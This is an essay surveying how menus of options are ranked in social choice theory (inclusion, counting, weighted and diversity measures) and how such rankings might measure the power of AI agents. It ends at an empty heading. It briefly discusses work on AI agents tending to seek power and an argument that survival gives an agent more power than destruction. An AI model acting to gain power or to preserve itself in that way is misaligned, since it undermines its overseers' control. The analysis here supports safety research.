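# Ranking opportunity sets as a measure of the power of AI agents

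## Menus, rankings and the idea of power as a range of options

An opportunity set, or menu, is the set of results from which an agent can pick one. Economists and philosophers rank menus to compare how much freedom, opportunity or power people have, and since the late 1970s they have worked out which rankings follow from which assumptions. AI researchers have more recently studied a similar question about AI agents, which are systems that choose actions to pursue a goal. Several of their measures of power compare the range of results an agent could bring about, regardless of what it actually does.

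An agent's actions are easier to observe, but they can be a poor guide to its power. Braham (2004), in *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*, distinguishes power, the ability to force an outcome, from success, getting what one wants. A slave whose wishes always match his master's is always successful but may have no power. It is just as easy to overlook power that an agent does have. John Stuart Mill deplored the power that Victorian law gave him over his wife and perhaps refused to use it, so a record of his conduct might not have revealed it. Abizadeh (2025), in *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power*, points out that Mill still had this power because he would have got his way if he had wanted to.

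With AI agents, a further reason is that observers may not know their goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, looks for a notion of power that supports predictions about agents whose final goals are unknown, so the notion cannot depend on those goals. Suppose an agent with access to a company's bank account has filed reports for a year without incident. Its record shows how it behaved under that year's instructions, but different instructions could lead it to use the account. The agent's menu of options alone doesn't give the probability that it will ever send money anywhere, so measuring its power is not enough to predict harm.

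### Menus, rankings and axioms

The formal work starts from a universal set, which contains all the options under discussion and is usually finite. A menu is any non-empty subset of it. The options are mutually exclusive, and exactly one comes about. If an agent can do two things together, doing both counts as a separate option.

A ranking is a relation between menus, "offers at least as much as", that is reflexive (every menu offers at least as much as itself) and transitive (if A offers at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then A offers at least as much as C). A complete ranking compares every pair of menus. A partial ranking leaves some pairs unranked, meaning that neither menu offers at least as much as the other. This differs from a tie, where each menu offers at least as much as the other. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, allows for partial rankings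 from the start because many plausible ways of comparing menus are partial.

An axiom is a condition that a ranking should satisfy. One example is monotonicity, the condition that adding an option never lowers a menu's rank. A characterisation theorem is a proof that only one ranking satisfies a particular list of axioms. In the best-known one in this field, Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990) derived the counting rule from three short axioms. This rule ranks menus by their number of options. Such theorems help to narrow disagreements, because anyone who rejects the ranking has to reject at least one of the axioms and can say which. Some of these theorems produce a usable rule such as counting. Others, as Ryan explains in *Freedom of Opportunity* (2012), show that a ranking behaves as if some hidden structure generated it, such as a utility function, which gives each option a number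 for how much the agent wants it.

### Freedom, option value and power

Whether an axiom is reasonable depends on what the ranking is for. *Ranking Sets of Objects* (Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik, 2001) illustrates this with two options, x and y, where x is better, and the three menus {x}, {y} and {x, y}. Someone who cares only about the final result will rank {x, y} and {x} equally, since x is available in both. Someone who cares only about freedom of choice will rank {x, y} first and treat {x} and {y} as equal, even though x is better. An agent that might change its mind will prefer {x, y} to {x} and {x} to {y}. The paper lists six rankings of these menus, with at least one sensible interpretation for each.

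People may value freedom of choice for itself. Foster gives the example of Jill, a new graduate who wants to be a civil engineer. Civil engineering might be the only occupation open to her, or she might choose it from a wide range. She becomes a civil engineer either way, but many people would say that she has something in the second case that she lacks in the first. Mill valued choice because he thought it develops a person's faculties, and Robert Nozick because he thought people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to a plan of their own.

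Option value is more practical. Suppose Jill is unsure which occupation she prefers, and by tomorrow may prefer teaching. A menu with both occupations is useful to her because she can follow whichever preference she turns out to have. If she were certain of her preference, the extra occupation would have no option value.

Power, in the sense that matters for AI agents, is the ability to affect results. Keith Dowding, discussed in *Power and Luck* (2012), distinguishes "outcome power", the ability to bring about or help bring about outcomes, from "social power", the ability to do so by deliberately changing other people's incentives. A menu of results fits outcome power most directly. Braham argues that the ability to affect results is also more basic than power over other people, because having power over someone requires some means of getting them to act.

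Braham and Manfred Holler also claim that a measure of power must ignore preferences, because power is a potential that an agent has regardless of what it wants. *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, a reply in the voting power literature, calls this a "dogmatic exclusion" and defends measures that assume players pursue their own interests strategically.

Whether an axiom is reasonable depends on which of these purposes the ranking serves. The requirement that all menus with a single option rank equally makes sense for freedom of choice, because a person with one option has no choice, however good the option is. It is wrong for option value. If Jill may come to want engineering or teaching but will never want to collect taxes, then {engineering} is worth more to her than {tax collecting}. It is less clear whether the requirement is right for power. An agent with only one possible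 result cannot influence anything by choosing, so in that sense all such agents are equally powerless, but somebody worried about danger will still care whether the one result is a filed report or an emptied account.

Strict monotonicity is the axiom that every added option raises a menu's rank. This axiom fails for the option value of Jill's menu, to which tax collecting adds nothing. But access to a bank account adds to what an AI agent can do, even if the agent has no present use for money, and even if its owner would much rather it had no access.

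People seem to make some of these distinctions without any theory. In *Freedom Counts*, Ferreira, Hanaki and colleagues (2023) showed 4,902 people in ten countries 15 pairs of menus about choosing a hospital, and asked which menu gave more freedom, which contained the best option and which was better overall. The large majority judged freedom as if by the size of the menu. When people judged which menu was better overall, rules based on the quality of the options were more common, though people varied a good deal. More than 80% at least once preferred the menu they thought freer even though its best option was no better than the other menu's. They did so in 48% of the cases where the two considerations conflicted, so freedom was far from decisive. A survey cannot settle which axioms are right, but this one suggests that a single ranking will not measure both freedom and overall value.

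### From an AI agent's situation to a menu

Many of the AI measures rely on a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting step by step. The model has a set of states in which the agent's world can be, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities fix how likely each next state is, given the current state and the action. A reward function attaches a number to each state. The discount rate, γ, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its full amount. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The value of a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect from following it, and the optimal value of a state s is the highest value that any policy achieves from there:

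V\*(s) = the maximum, over all policies, of the expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, where s₀ = s.

Suppose an office assistant has three states: Idle, Drafting and Off. From Idle it can wait, start drafting or shut down. From Drafting it can continue or return to Idle. Once in Off, it cannot leave. Every action always has the same effect, the reward is 1 for each step in Drafting and 0 otherwise, and γ is 0.9. Starting from Idle, the best policy is to begin drafting and never stop, so the optimal value of Idle is 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. Alternating between Idle and Drafting has a value of about 4.7, and waiting or shutting down has a value of 0.

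The assistant's menu in Idle could be the three actions available there, the three states it can reach, or its policies. There are six policies (three choices in Idle times two in Drafting), but they lead to only four different futures: idle for ever, drafting for ever, alternating, or off for ever. This is because the choice in Drafting makes no difference if the assistant never goes there. The choice between these menus can matter. When the assistant moves from Idle to Drafting, its actions fall from three to two, but it still has four possible futures, compared with one in Off.

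Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, build their menus from policies. For each policy they record how much time, discounted by γ, the agent can expect to spend in each state, and the set of these records is the agent's menu. A policy's value is the sum of the time spent in each state multiplied by that state's reward. The environment therefore fixes the menu, and the reward function only determines which option is best. For this reason, the optimal value for one reward function is a bad measure of the range of options. If the assistant's reward were 1 in Off and 0 elsewhere, the optimal value of Off would be 10 and that of Idle only 9, although Off has only one possible future. Their measure, POWER, deals with this by averaging over many reward functions.

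The items on a menu can be defined in other ways. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that an outcome could be a visit to a state, a whole trajectory or the receipt of a physical item. Tarsney uses decision trees, which branch at each choice and each chance event. A strategy for the whole tree produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome, and the agent's menu is the set of lotteries its strategies can produce. Menus of single actions are the simplest to write down, since a list of an agent's tools and permissions is nearly one already. But they leave out what an action leads to, such as whether opening a file is trivial or is the step that makes everything else possible.

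All these methods face a difficulty when other people help determine the results of an agent's actions. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering pizza, each so deferential that any of them could get any topping just by suggesting it. Given the others' dispositions, each friend has absolute power over the order. Under Dowding's definition they would not, because power depends on how an actor would fare if other people's preferences varied, and in many of those cases somebody would object to the topping. Other people may also act without being asked. Abizadeh describes a mafia godfather whose henchmen anticipate his wishes, and counts this as power, while Dowding and Brian Barry count such benefits as luck. A menu that lists only the results of an agent's own actions also excludes these benefits from the agent's power, though perhaps not by deliberate choice.

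### Set inclusion

Nearly everyone accepts ranking by set inclusion, on which menu A offers at least as much as menu B if A contains every option in B. Foster thinks few would deny this, and Barberà and colleagues call it "unexceptionable". Tarsney takes inclusion between sets of lotteries as his simplest ranking of power, and applies it to survival. A destroyed agent can do nothing, so only one lottery is available to it. With a little idealisation, a surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, and it also has other strategies. Survival therefore offers at least as much power as destruction, whatever the agent's goals.

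The exceptions concern what a menu is worth to the person choosing. Ferreira and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which more than a quarter of the subjects preferred to have tempting options removed. A dieter may well be better off without cake on the menu, even though having it there lets the dieter do more.

The claim that A offers at least as much as B *only* if A contains B is much stronger, and its problem is that it leaves many pairs of menus unranked. Amartya Sen assumed it when he proved that in a competitive market equilibrium nobody's freedom can increase without somebody else's decreasing. Barberà and colleagues consider the assumption "extremely strong" and report that Sen's result may fail without it.

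Consider an office agent for which an administrator can choose between two permission settings. Each setting allows exactly one of the listed results:

- Menu P is {report as PDF, report as Word file, report as plain text}.
- Menu Q is {report as PDF, payment sent}.

Inclusion cannot rank P against Q because each menu contains a result the other lacks (the Word file in P, the payment in Q). It can only place both below a setting that allows all four results.

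This is common even with so few options. Four options make 15 menus and 105 pairs of different menus, of which inclusion ranks 50. With n options, there are 3ⁿ ways for one menu to lie inside another, because each option is in both menus, in the larger one only, or in neither. Leaving out empty menus and pairs of identical ones brings this down to 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1. The total number of pairs grows much faster, roughly as 4ⁿ/2, so inclusion ranks about 11% of pairs with ten options and about 0.6% with twenty. These figures count all pairs equally, and the choices that agents actually face are not a random sample of them. Still, Tarsney expects that inclusion will rarely if ever rank a real agent's options, because most actions close off some possibilities that other actions leave open.

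## Counting the options

The counting rule compares menus only by their number of options, so it ranks every pair, including those that inclusion leaves unranked. For the office agent, menu P (a report as PDF, Word file or plain text) ranks above menu Q (a report as PDF, or a payment) because P has three options and Q has two. This is an odd result if the administrator worries that the agent might move money, which only Q allows.

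In *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, Pattanaik and Xu (1990) derived the counting rule from three axioms that all look plausible, although they call counting a "naive principle".

### Three axioms and a proof

The theorem needs some notation. A ≿ B means that menu A offers at least as much as menu B. A ≻ B means that A offers more, so A ≿ B holds and B ≿ A does not. A ∼ B means that they tie. The symbol ∪ joins two menus into one, and |A| is the number of options in A. The axioms are:

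- Anonymity for single-option menus: {x} ∼ {y} for any options x and y. All single-option menus tie.
- Strict monotonicity from one option to two: {x, y} ≻ {x} whenever x and y are different. A second option always adds something.
- Independence: if option z is in neither A nor B, then A ≿ B if and only if A ∪ {z} ≿ B ∪ {z}. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared one from both, leaves their order unchanged.

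By the theorem, a reflexive and transitive ranking satisfies all three axioms if and only if it is the counting rule, under which A ≿ B exactly when |A| ≥ |B|.

Anonymity and strict monotonicity, as stated here, concern only menus with one or two options. Independence extends them to larger menus. The comparison of P and Q shows how:

1. By anonymity, {Word file} ∼ {payment}.
2. Add the PDF to both menus. By independence, {PDF, Word file} ∼ {PDF, payment}, and the menu on the right is Q.
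3. By strict monotonicity, {Word file, plain text} ≻ {Word file}. Add the PDF to both again, and independence gives P ≻ {PDF, Word file}.

Transitivity then gives P ≻ Q. No step mentions what a payment is or what it might do.

The general proof uses the same ideas. Counting satisfies the axioms because all single-option menus have a count of one, two is more than one, and adding an option to both menus raises both counts equally. Showing that no other ranking satisfies them is harder. Foster starts by extending anonymity and strict monotonicity to menus of every size.

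Strict monotonicity is the easier of the two to prove. Suppose menu B contains everything in A and one more option, b. For any option a in A, the axiom gives {a, b} ≻ {a}. Independence preserves this order as we add the rest of A to both sides, one option at a time, so B ≻ A. If B has several extra options, the same argument applies to each in turn, and B ≻ A follows by transitivity.

For anonymity, suppose that all menus with k − 1 options tie, and let A and B have k options each. There are two cases:

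- If A and B share an option, remove it from both. The remaining menus have k − 1 options, so they tie, and by independence A and B tie too.
- If they share nothing, take a out of A and b out of B, leaving A′ and B′. These tie by assumption, and adding a to both gives A ∼ B′ ∪ {a}. Also, {a} ∼ {b}, and adding the options in B′ to both sides gives B′ ∪ {a} ∼ B. So A ∼ B by transitivity.

Since all single-option menus tie, this argument shows that all two-option menus tie, then all three-option menus, and so on.

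We still have to compare menus of different sizes. If A has at least as many options as B, choose a menu C inside A that is exactly as large as B. Then A ≿ C, by strict monotonicity or because C is A itself, and C ∼ B by anonymity, so A ≿ B. If A has fewer options than B, choose a menu C that contains A and is as large as B. Then B ∼ C and C ≻ A, so B ≻ A. Therefore A ≿ B exactly when A has at least as many options as B, which is the counting rule.

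No single axiom requires the ranking to be complete, but Foster emphasises that completeness follows from the axioms together. Set inclusion satisfies independence and strict monotonicity. It fails only anonymity, because it leaves single-option menus such as {Word file} and {payment} unranked. With the office agent's four results, inclusion leaves 55 of the 105 pairs of menus unranked, and six of these are pairs of single-option menus. Anonymity makes those six pairs tie, and the axioms then settle the other 49.

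### Which axiom does the work

Foster then weakens the axioms to see how much of the result still holds. He starts with strict monotonicity, which he considers open to question because it treats every added option as an improvement, whatever the option is like. The weak version requires only that {x, y} ≿ {x}, so that adding a second option never makes the set worse.

This change allows only one more ranking, the trivial one, on which all menus are equal. Take any two options x and y. If {x, y} ≻ {y}, then by anonymity every two-option menu ranks above every single-option menu. Strict monotonicity therefore still holds, so the ranking is counting. If instead {x, y} ∼ {y}, then every two-option menu ties with every single-option menu. Independence extends these ties to any two menus whose sizes differ by one, and transitivity extends them to all menus.

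Strict monotonicity therefore contributes less than it seems to. It makes one-option and two-option menus comparable and determines which ranks higher. Foster notes that comparability alone, together with the other axioms, would leave three possible rankings: counting, the trivial ranking, and reverse counting, where fewer options are better.

His other change is to independence. He accepts that if A ≿ B, then A ∪ {z} ≿ B ∪ {z}, but he objects to the converse. Suppose Jill, the graduate, prefers teaching to tax collecting but wants to be a civil engineer more than either. For her, {teaching} is worth more than {tax collecting}. But if both menus also include engineering, she will choose it from either one, so they are worth the same. Full independence rules this out, because it requires two menus that are worth the same with engineering to be worth the same without it.

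Only capped counts satisfy anonymity, weak monotonicity and the adding half of independence. A capped count ranks menus by their number of options up to some limit k, so all menus with k or more options tie. A cap of 1 gives the trivial ranking, and a cap equal to the total number of options gives ordinary counting.

The remaining axioms still ensure that a menu's rank depends only on its size and never falls as the size grows. Suppose a fourth option adds nothing, so that a menu with three options ties with a larger one with four. Adding the same new option to both preserves the tie, so menus with four and five options also tie. The same step can be repeated, so if an extra option adds nothing at one size, it adds nothing at any larger size.

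The following table lists the rankings remaining under each combination. Every row assumes anonymity for single-option menus, and n is the total number of options.

| Monotonicity | Independence | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Adding and removing | Counting |
| Weak | Adding and removing | Counting, trivial ranking |
| Strict | Adding only | Counts capped at any k from 2 to n |
| Weak | Adding only | Counts capped at any k from 1 to n |

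Foster concludes that anonymity is the key axiom. If anonymity is kept, weakening the other axioms in these ways only changes where the count stops. With a cap of 2, P and Q tie, since each offers some choice. With a cap of 3 or 4, P ranks above Q, and Q does not rank above P under any cap.

### Weighted counts

Without anonymity, the natural generalisation is to give each option a positive weight and add up the weights of the options on each menu. Foster reaches this rule by writing each menu as a row of ones and zeros that show which options it contains. If the order is PDF, Word file, plain text, payment, then P is (1, 1, 1, 0) and Q is (1, 0, 0, 1). The counting rule adds up the entries in each row, while a weighted count first multiplies each entry by its option's weight. The theorem becomes a result about when a ranking has such an additive form, and anonymity makes all the entries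 count equally.

Foster asks whether a complete ranking that satisfies strict monotonicity and independence must be a weighted count, but he doesn't prove it. With five or more options, those conditions are not enough. A theorem by Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy uses a stronger condition. They consider several people who share a limited supply of options and all rank menus in the same way. They assume that a menu always ranks above any smaller menu inside it, and that reallocating options among people cannot give everybody more freedom. Under these assumptions, options can be given weights so that menus are ranked by their total weight. The reallocation assumption is also necessary for such a ranking, because moving options between people leaves the overall weight unchanged and so cannot raise everybody's total.

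The ranking of P and Q depends on the weights. Both menus contain the PDF, so its weight makes no difference, and Q ranks higher if the payment weighs more than the Word file and the plain text together. With a weight of 5 for the payment and 1 for everything else, Q scores 6 and P scores 3. All positive weights agree only on the rankings given by inclusion, because if B has even one option that A lacks, a large enough weight on that option puts B ahead.

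So weighted counts can avoid the odd ranking of P and Q, but only after someone decides how much a payment matters compared with a file format, and the axioms don't help with that decision.

### Objections to the axioms

Van Hees (2004) explains in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* that Pattanaik and Xu saw their theorem as a kind of impossibility result. They thought counting was so naive that at least one of the axioms had to be rejected. They faulted independence, because a red car seems to add more choice to {train} than to {blue car}. This example counts against the half of independence that concerns adding options, which Foster regards as uncontroversial.

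Amartya Sen blames anonymity. He imagines two cases, one in which he can only get home from the office by hopping on one leg, and another in which he can only walk home normally. Anonymity implies that he is equally free in both. Sen finds this absurd because he would much rather walk, and he concludes that judgements about a person's effective freedom have to take their preferences into account.

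The hopping example also counts against strict monotonicity, because permission to hop home hardly makes Sen freer if he can already walk there. Gekker and Piggins (2009), in *Evaluating Opportunities When People are Uncertainty Averse*, object to the axiom because a person may not know how good the added option is. They replace strict monotonicity with an axiom about aversion to uncertainty.

Foster's results show that if hopping adds nothing to {walking}, anonymity and the adding half of independence imply that no option adds anything to any menu. Anyone who rejects strict monotonicity because they think only some options are worthless must therefore also reject one of those two axioms.

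One reply to Sen is that his example concerns the value of freedom and not its extent. Van Hees argues that a person's preferences matter for how valuable their freedom is, but are not needed to say how much freedom they have. On this view, Sen has equally little choice about how to get home in both cases, though one case is much better for him. Sen drew a similar distinction in *Freedom of Choice* (1987), between the extent of freedom and its importance to well-being. The distinction also fits the hospital survey by Ferreira and colleagues, in which most people judged freedom as if by counting options but judged menus overall in other ways.

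The distinction suits the theorem's original purpose. Foster notes that Pattanaik and Xu were concerned with the intrinsic value of freedom rather than its use in getting something else, and Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, also describes their ranking as capturing an intrinsic aspect. But the distinction answers Sen only if one wants to measure the extent of freedom. If Sen's employer were deciding which of the two permissions to grant, a ranking that treated them equally would not help.

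Foster offers a different defence, that the theorem shows what is possible with very little information. The complaint that counting ignores the quality of options has little force when no information distinguishes one option from another. He adds that this situation is unrealistic. Where people's preferences are known, supporters of anonymity have to explain why a measure should ignore those preferences.

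Even a real lack of information doesn't justify anonymity, which requires {x} and {y} to tie. Someone who knows nothing about x and y has no reason to rank either menu above the other, but that is a reason to leave them unranked, as inclusion does. The proof uses these ties to rank all the other menus. Foster writes of the "severe incompleteness" of inclusion and the "profound arbitrariness" of counting. A stronger argument for treating options alike would need a positive reason, such as an agent that is equally likely to have any preference, in which case counting can emerge as a special case of flexibility.

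### From a person's freedom to an agent's power

The literature on counting options is about freedom, but it extends easily to power. Sen reports that the economist Frank Knight thought a citizen who cannot afford something should be said to lack the power to buy it, not the freedom. Sen replies that the word may not matter much, as long as what people can actually do gets the attention it deserves. A menu describes what someone can actually do, so it can represent either freedom or power. But the axioms are not equally plausible for a person's freedom and an AI agent's power.

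Strict monotonicity is more plausible for power, because the objections to it depend on what the added option is worth to the person choosing. An agent's power doesn't depend on that, as in the bank account example. But a fourth file format adds very little power, and strict monotonicity doesn't measure how much an option adds.

Foster mentions Walter Bossert's point that the theorem assumes people fully control their choices, with no chance of carrying out an undesirable option by accident. This is a strong assumption for an AI agent. Suppose an agent can reliably file a report, and an administrator gives it a tool that can erase a database. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the agent will call this tool by mistake while filing the report, it can no longer guarantee both a filed report and an intact database. A riskier option has replaced one of its old options, so the new menu doesn't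 contain everything on the old menu. Monotonicity therefore doesn't determine which menu ranks higher, even though the agent has gained a tool.

For independence, the answer depends on the half. The removing half is easier to defend for power than for option value. Foster's objection to it relies on one option making others redundant, as engineering does for Jill when her preference is known. If an agent's goals could be anything, no result is redundant, because the agent might want the one that an observer would least expect.

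The adding half is harder to defend, especially if the menu is a list of permissions. Ryan asks of any freedom ranking whether its options are mutually exclusive, like whole courses of life, or can be held together, like separate freedoms. Pattanaik and Xu's theorem is about mutually exclusive options, but an agent can usually hold several permissions at once. Permission to send email adds much more power to an agent that can read confidential files than to one that can look up the weather, because the first agent can now leak the files. An administrator who counts permissions will miss this difference. Listing the results of using permissions together would include the leak, but the counting rule would still give leaking the files the same weight as emailing a weather forecast.

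Anonymity is the most difficult case. Suppose one agent can only produce a harmless report and another can only erase a database. Anonymity ranks them equally. Sen's objection to this has less force here, because it appeals to the chooser's own preferences, and an AI agent may have no known preferences. The argument that an agent without a choice has no power also supports the tie. But the defence from lack of information fails, because the administrator may know nothing about the agent's goals but surely knows the difference between a report and an erased database.

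The problem is clearer when both agents can also do nothing. One can then produce a report or do nothing, and the other can erase the database or do nothing. Because the single-option menus tie, the adding half of independence requires these larger menus to tie as well. But the second agent's choice now determines whether the database survives, while the first agent's choice affects only whether a report exists. Someone who thinks that an agent with no choice has no power can therefore keep anonymity for single-option menus and reject the adding half of independence.

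The ranking of P and Q depends on the same step. The menus {Word file} and {payment} may well tie when each is an agent's only option. Once the PDF is added to both, one agent can choose between two file formats and the other can decide whether money leaves the account. Under the axioms, these two agents are equally powerful, and P then ranks above Q because it also includes plain text.

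## Similar options and how finely to divide them

The counting rule gives a near-copy of an option the same weight as an entirely new one. In Pattanaik and Xu's transport example, {train, red car} therefore ties with {blue car, red car}, although the options in the second menu differ only in colour.

Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, accept the tie between {train} and {blue car}, since a traveller has no alternative in either case. They object only to the tie between {train, red car} and {blue car, red car}, which follows from the half of independence that covers adding the same option to both menus.

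Van Hees replaces independence with a condition under which the effect of a new option depends on its distance from the options already on the menu, where distance is a numerical measure of how different two options are. Counting satisfies this condition only if all options are equally far apart, so counting implicitly assumes that they are. He also notes that the philosopher Ian Carter denies that the diversity of a person's options affects their freedom at all.

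### Counting kinds

In *On diversity and freedom of choice* (2000), Pattanaik and Xu rank menus by how many kinds of option they contain. Given a list of which pairs of options are similar, they divide each menu into as few groups as possible, with all the options in a group similar to one another. Menus with more groups rank higher. Suppose the three report formats are similar to one another and none is similar to a payment. Then P has one group and Q has two, so Q ranks above P.

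In *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002) set out the three axioms behind this rule. One is anonymity for single-option menus. Another is a version of monotonicity for menus whose options are all similar to one another. Under this axiom, a new option adds nothing if it is similar to every option already on the menu, and adds something if it is dissimilar to at least one.

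The remaining axiom takes the place of independence. Suppose A offers at least as much as B, and we add a group of similar options to each, where the group added to A offers at least as much as the group added to B. If the addition raises A's number of groups, the enlarged A must offer at least as much as the enlarged B. Adding the red car to {train} raises the number, so {train, red car} offers at least as much as {blue car, red car}. Adding it to {blue car} does not, so the axiom doesn't imply the reverse, and the tie no longer follows. However, the axiom already refers to the smallest number of groups, which is the quantity that needs justifying, so the theorem gives the rule less independent support than the 1990 axioms give to counting.

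The result for P and Q depends on which pairs are listed as similar. Word files may count as similar to PDFs, because both preserve the layout, and to plain text, because both are easy to edit, while PDFs and plain text are not similar to each other. In that case, P must be divided into two groups and ties with Q.

The rule also treats any two options as either similar or dissimilar. Van Hees objects that if all the options are dissimilar, {blue train, red bus} ties with {blue train, red wine}. In the same way, an agent that can produce a PDF or a calendar invitation would tie with one that can produce a PDF or send a payment.

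### The most dissimilar pair

Bervoets and Gravel allow many degrees of dissimilarity but don't assign them numbers. They expect most biologists to agree that a chimpanzee and a bee differ more than a trout and a salmon, but not that the difference is exactly twice as large. Their rule ranks each menu by its most dissimilar pair. If a PDF differs more from a payment than any two of the formats differ from each other, Q ranks above P.

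The rule follows from three axioms. Menus with one or two options rank by how dissimilar those options are, and adding an option never lowers a menu's rank. The third axiom concerns a menu A and three menus B, C and D that have no options in common. If A offers at least as much as any two of B, C and D combined, it also offers at least as much as all three combined. The same holds with "more than" in place of "at least as much as".

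The proof starts with pairs of options. Suppose walking and taking the train differ at least as much as any two of x, y and z. Then {foot, train} offers at least as much as {x, y}, {x, z} and {y, z}, and therefore at least as much as {x, y, z}. We can repeat this step to add more options, so no number of moderate differences can outweigh one large difference.

Oddly, this means that in one of their examples {foot, train} ties with the full menu of foot, train, bike and car, because walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar of the four ways to travel. Bervoets and Gravel suggest breaking such ties by comparing the next most dissimilar pairs. But a large menu that lacks the most dissimilar pair would still rank below that pair alone.

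Klemisch-Ahlert's ranking by range has a similar problem. She treats options as points in space and compares menus by their convex hulls, where a menu's hull is the smallest region that contains all its points and every straight line between them. If the options are opinions on a left-right scale, the hull is the stretch from the leftmost permitted opinion to the rightmost. Van Hees objects that people who may express only the two extremes would then have as much freedom of speech as people who may also express everything in between.

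Klemisch-Ahlert accepts this because she thinks the extreme opinions are the main factor in how much freedom of speech people have. Van Hees points out that a country that bans only extreme right-wing opinions would then offer less freedom of speech than one that permits only the two extremes.

Both rankings also measure power poorly. If a PDF and a payment are the most dissimilar results an agent could produce, Bervoets and Gravel's rule would give the agent the same rank even if it could also email clients and erase files.

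### Adding up the differences

The economist Martin Weitzman proposed adding up distances. Nehring and Puppe, in *Diversity*, give his basic formula for the value v of a menu S when option x joins it:

v(S ∪ {x}) − v(S) = the smallest distance between x and any option in S.

A near-copy therefore adds little. Suppose each format is at distance 1 from the others and distance 6 from the payment, and any menu with only one option has a value of 6. Then P has a value of 6 + 1 + 1 = 8, and Q has a value of 6 + 6 = 12.

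The total can depend on the order in which we add the options. For the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, ignoring the value of the starting point, adding 1 and then 2 to {0} gives 1 + 1 = 2, but adding 2 and then 1 gives 2 + 1 = 3. Every order gives the same total only if, among any three options, the two largest distances are equal. This is true of the office agent's four results but not of points on a line. Weitzman also has a general version, which Bossert and colleagues show is equivalent to a simple procedure. The procedure removes the option closest to the others, records its distance from its nearest neighbour, and repeats until one option is left. The menu's score is the sum of the recorded distances. For the three points, this removes 1 first and gives 1 + 2 = 3.

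Van Hees shows that points on a line cause trouble for a more ambitious condition. It says that when we add one of two options to a menu, the option further from the menu adds more, and equally distant options add the same. If we measure distance to the nearest option on the menu, no transitive ranking can satisfy this condition even for four evenly spaced points:

- Start with {1, 4}. Points 2 and 3 are both one step away, so {1, 2, 4} ∼ {1, 3, 4}.
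- Start with {3, 4}. Point 1 is two steps away and point 2 is one step away, so {1, 3, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
- Start with {2, 4}. Points 1 and 3 are both one step away, so {1, 2, 4} ∼ {2, 3, 4}.

The comparisons from {1, 4} and {3, 4} together imply {1, 2, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}, which contradicts the comparison from {2, 4}. Using the average or total distance instead also produces a contradiction if we add the requirement that a near-copy never adds more than a clearly different option. Weitzman's measure avoids these contradictions because it satisfies only a weaker form of independence.

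In *A Theory of Diversity*, Nehring and Puppe (2002) give each attribute a weight and value a menu by the total weight of the attributes that at least one of its options has. An attribute counts only once, however many options share it. Suppose "is a report" has a weight of 5, each format has its own attribute with a weight of 1, and "is a payment" has a weight of 6. Then P has a value of 5 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8, and Q has a value of 5 + 1 + 6 = 12.

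Nehring and Puppe prove that Weitzman's basic formula holds exactly when the attributes form a hierarchy, meaning that for any two attributes, either no option has both or every option with one also has the other.

A weighted count of options could not give this result. All four single-option menus have a value of 6, so the count would have to weight the options equally and would rank P higher. Under the attribute measure, a Word file is worth 6 on its own but adds only 1 to a menu that already includes a PDF. An option never adds more to a larger menu than to a smaller one inside it and can add less, which is why the measure departs from independence.

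Attributes can also capture differences between menus that distances between pairs of options don't. Nehring and Puppe give an abstract example that we can apply to four computer systems, each of which is off (0) or on (1). One agent can choose from 0000, 0011, 1010 and 0110, and another from 0000, 0011, 1010 and 1001. In both menus, any two options differ in exactly two systems, so a measure based only on the number of differing systems ranks the menus equally. But only the first agent can turn on the second system, by choosing 0110. If that system sends payments, this is the difference an administrator most needs to know about.

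The disadvantage is that attributes require many more judgements. Ten options allow up to 1,023 different attributes, compared with at most 90 distances.

### The problem of grain

Giving near-copies a small weight does not entirely solve the problem, because small weights add up. With the weights above, a menu of eight report formats has a value of 5 + 8 = 13, so it ranks above Q. The ranking still depends on the grain, which is how finely we tell results apart before counting or comparing them.

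People's options are usually described at a conventional level of detail. Travellers choose between trains and cars, for example, without treating each way of turning the steering wheel as a separate option. An artificial agent's options often come from a software interface, whose designer may have chosen the actions and time steps for convenience. Suppose an agent makes ten moves on a line, each one step left or right. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible action sequences but only 11 possible end positions, because the end position depends only on the number of moves to the right, which can be anything from 0 to 10. Of these sequences, 252 return the agent to its starting point, and only one takes it ten steps to the right.

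A second agent can go to any of 20 rooms in a single action. The agent on the line has more action sequences (1,024 against 20), but the second agent has more end positions (20 against 11). The counting rule can therefore rank either agent first, depending on whether we count action sequences or end positions.

The choice of time step has a similar effect. If we divide each move into two half-steps and let the agent choose the direction of each, it has more than a million action sequences and 21 end positions. Only the range stays the same, at 20 full steps from one end to the other.

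The same problem is extreme for agents that write text. If an agent can choose between two synonyms at ten places in a report, it can file 1,024 different reports. The counting rule therefore ranks it as more powerful than an agent that can pay any one of 1,000 suppliers. We could treat reports with the same meaning as one option, perhaps using learned text embeddings, which represent texts as points in space. But grouping options too broadly can hide differences in power. If "payment" is a single option, the rule ranks an agent that can only send one euro to one supplier equally with an agent that can send any amount to anyone.

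For the agent on the line, 11 is the right count if only its final position matters. But if the agent sets off an alarm whenever it passes a certain point, two sequences with the same end position can have different results.

One way to make a measure less sensitive to how finely we divide options is to split each option's weight among its parts. If the Word file has a weight of 1 and we divide it into 1,024 wordings, the weights of the wordings should still add up to 1. The total then behaves like a length or an area, which stays the same however many pieces we cut it into.

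### Infinitely many options

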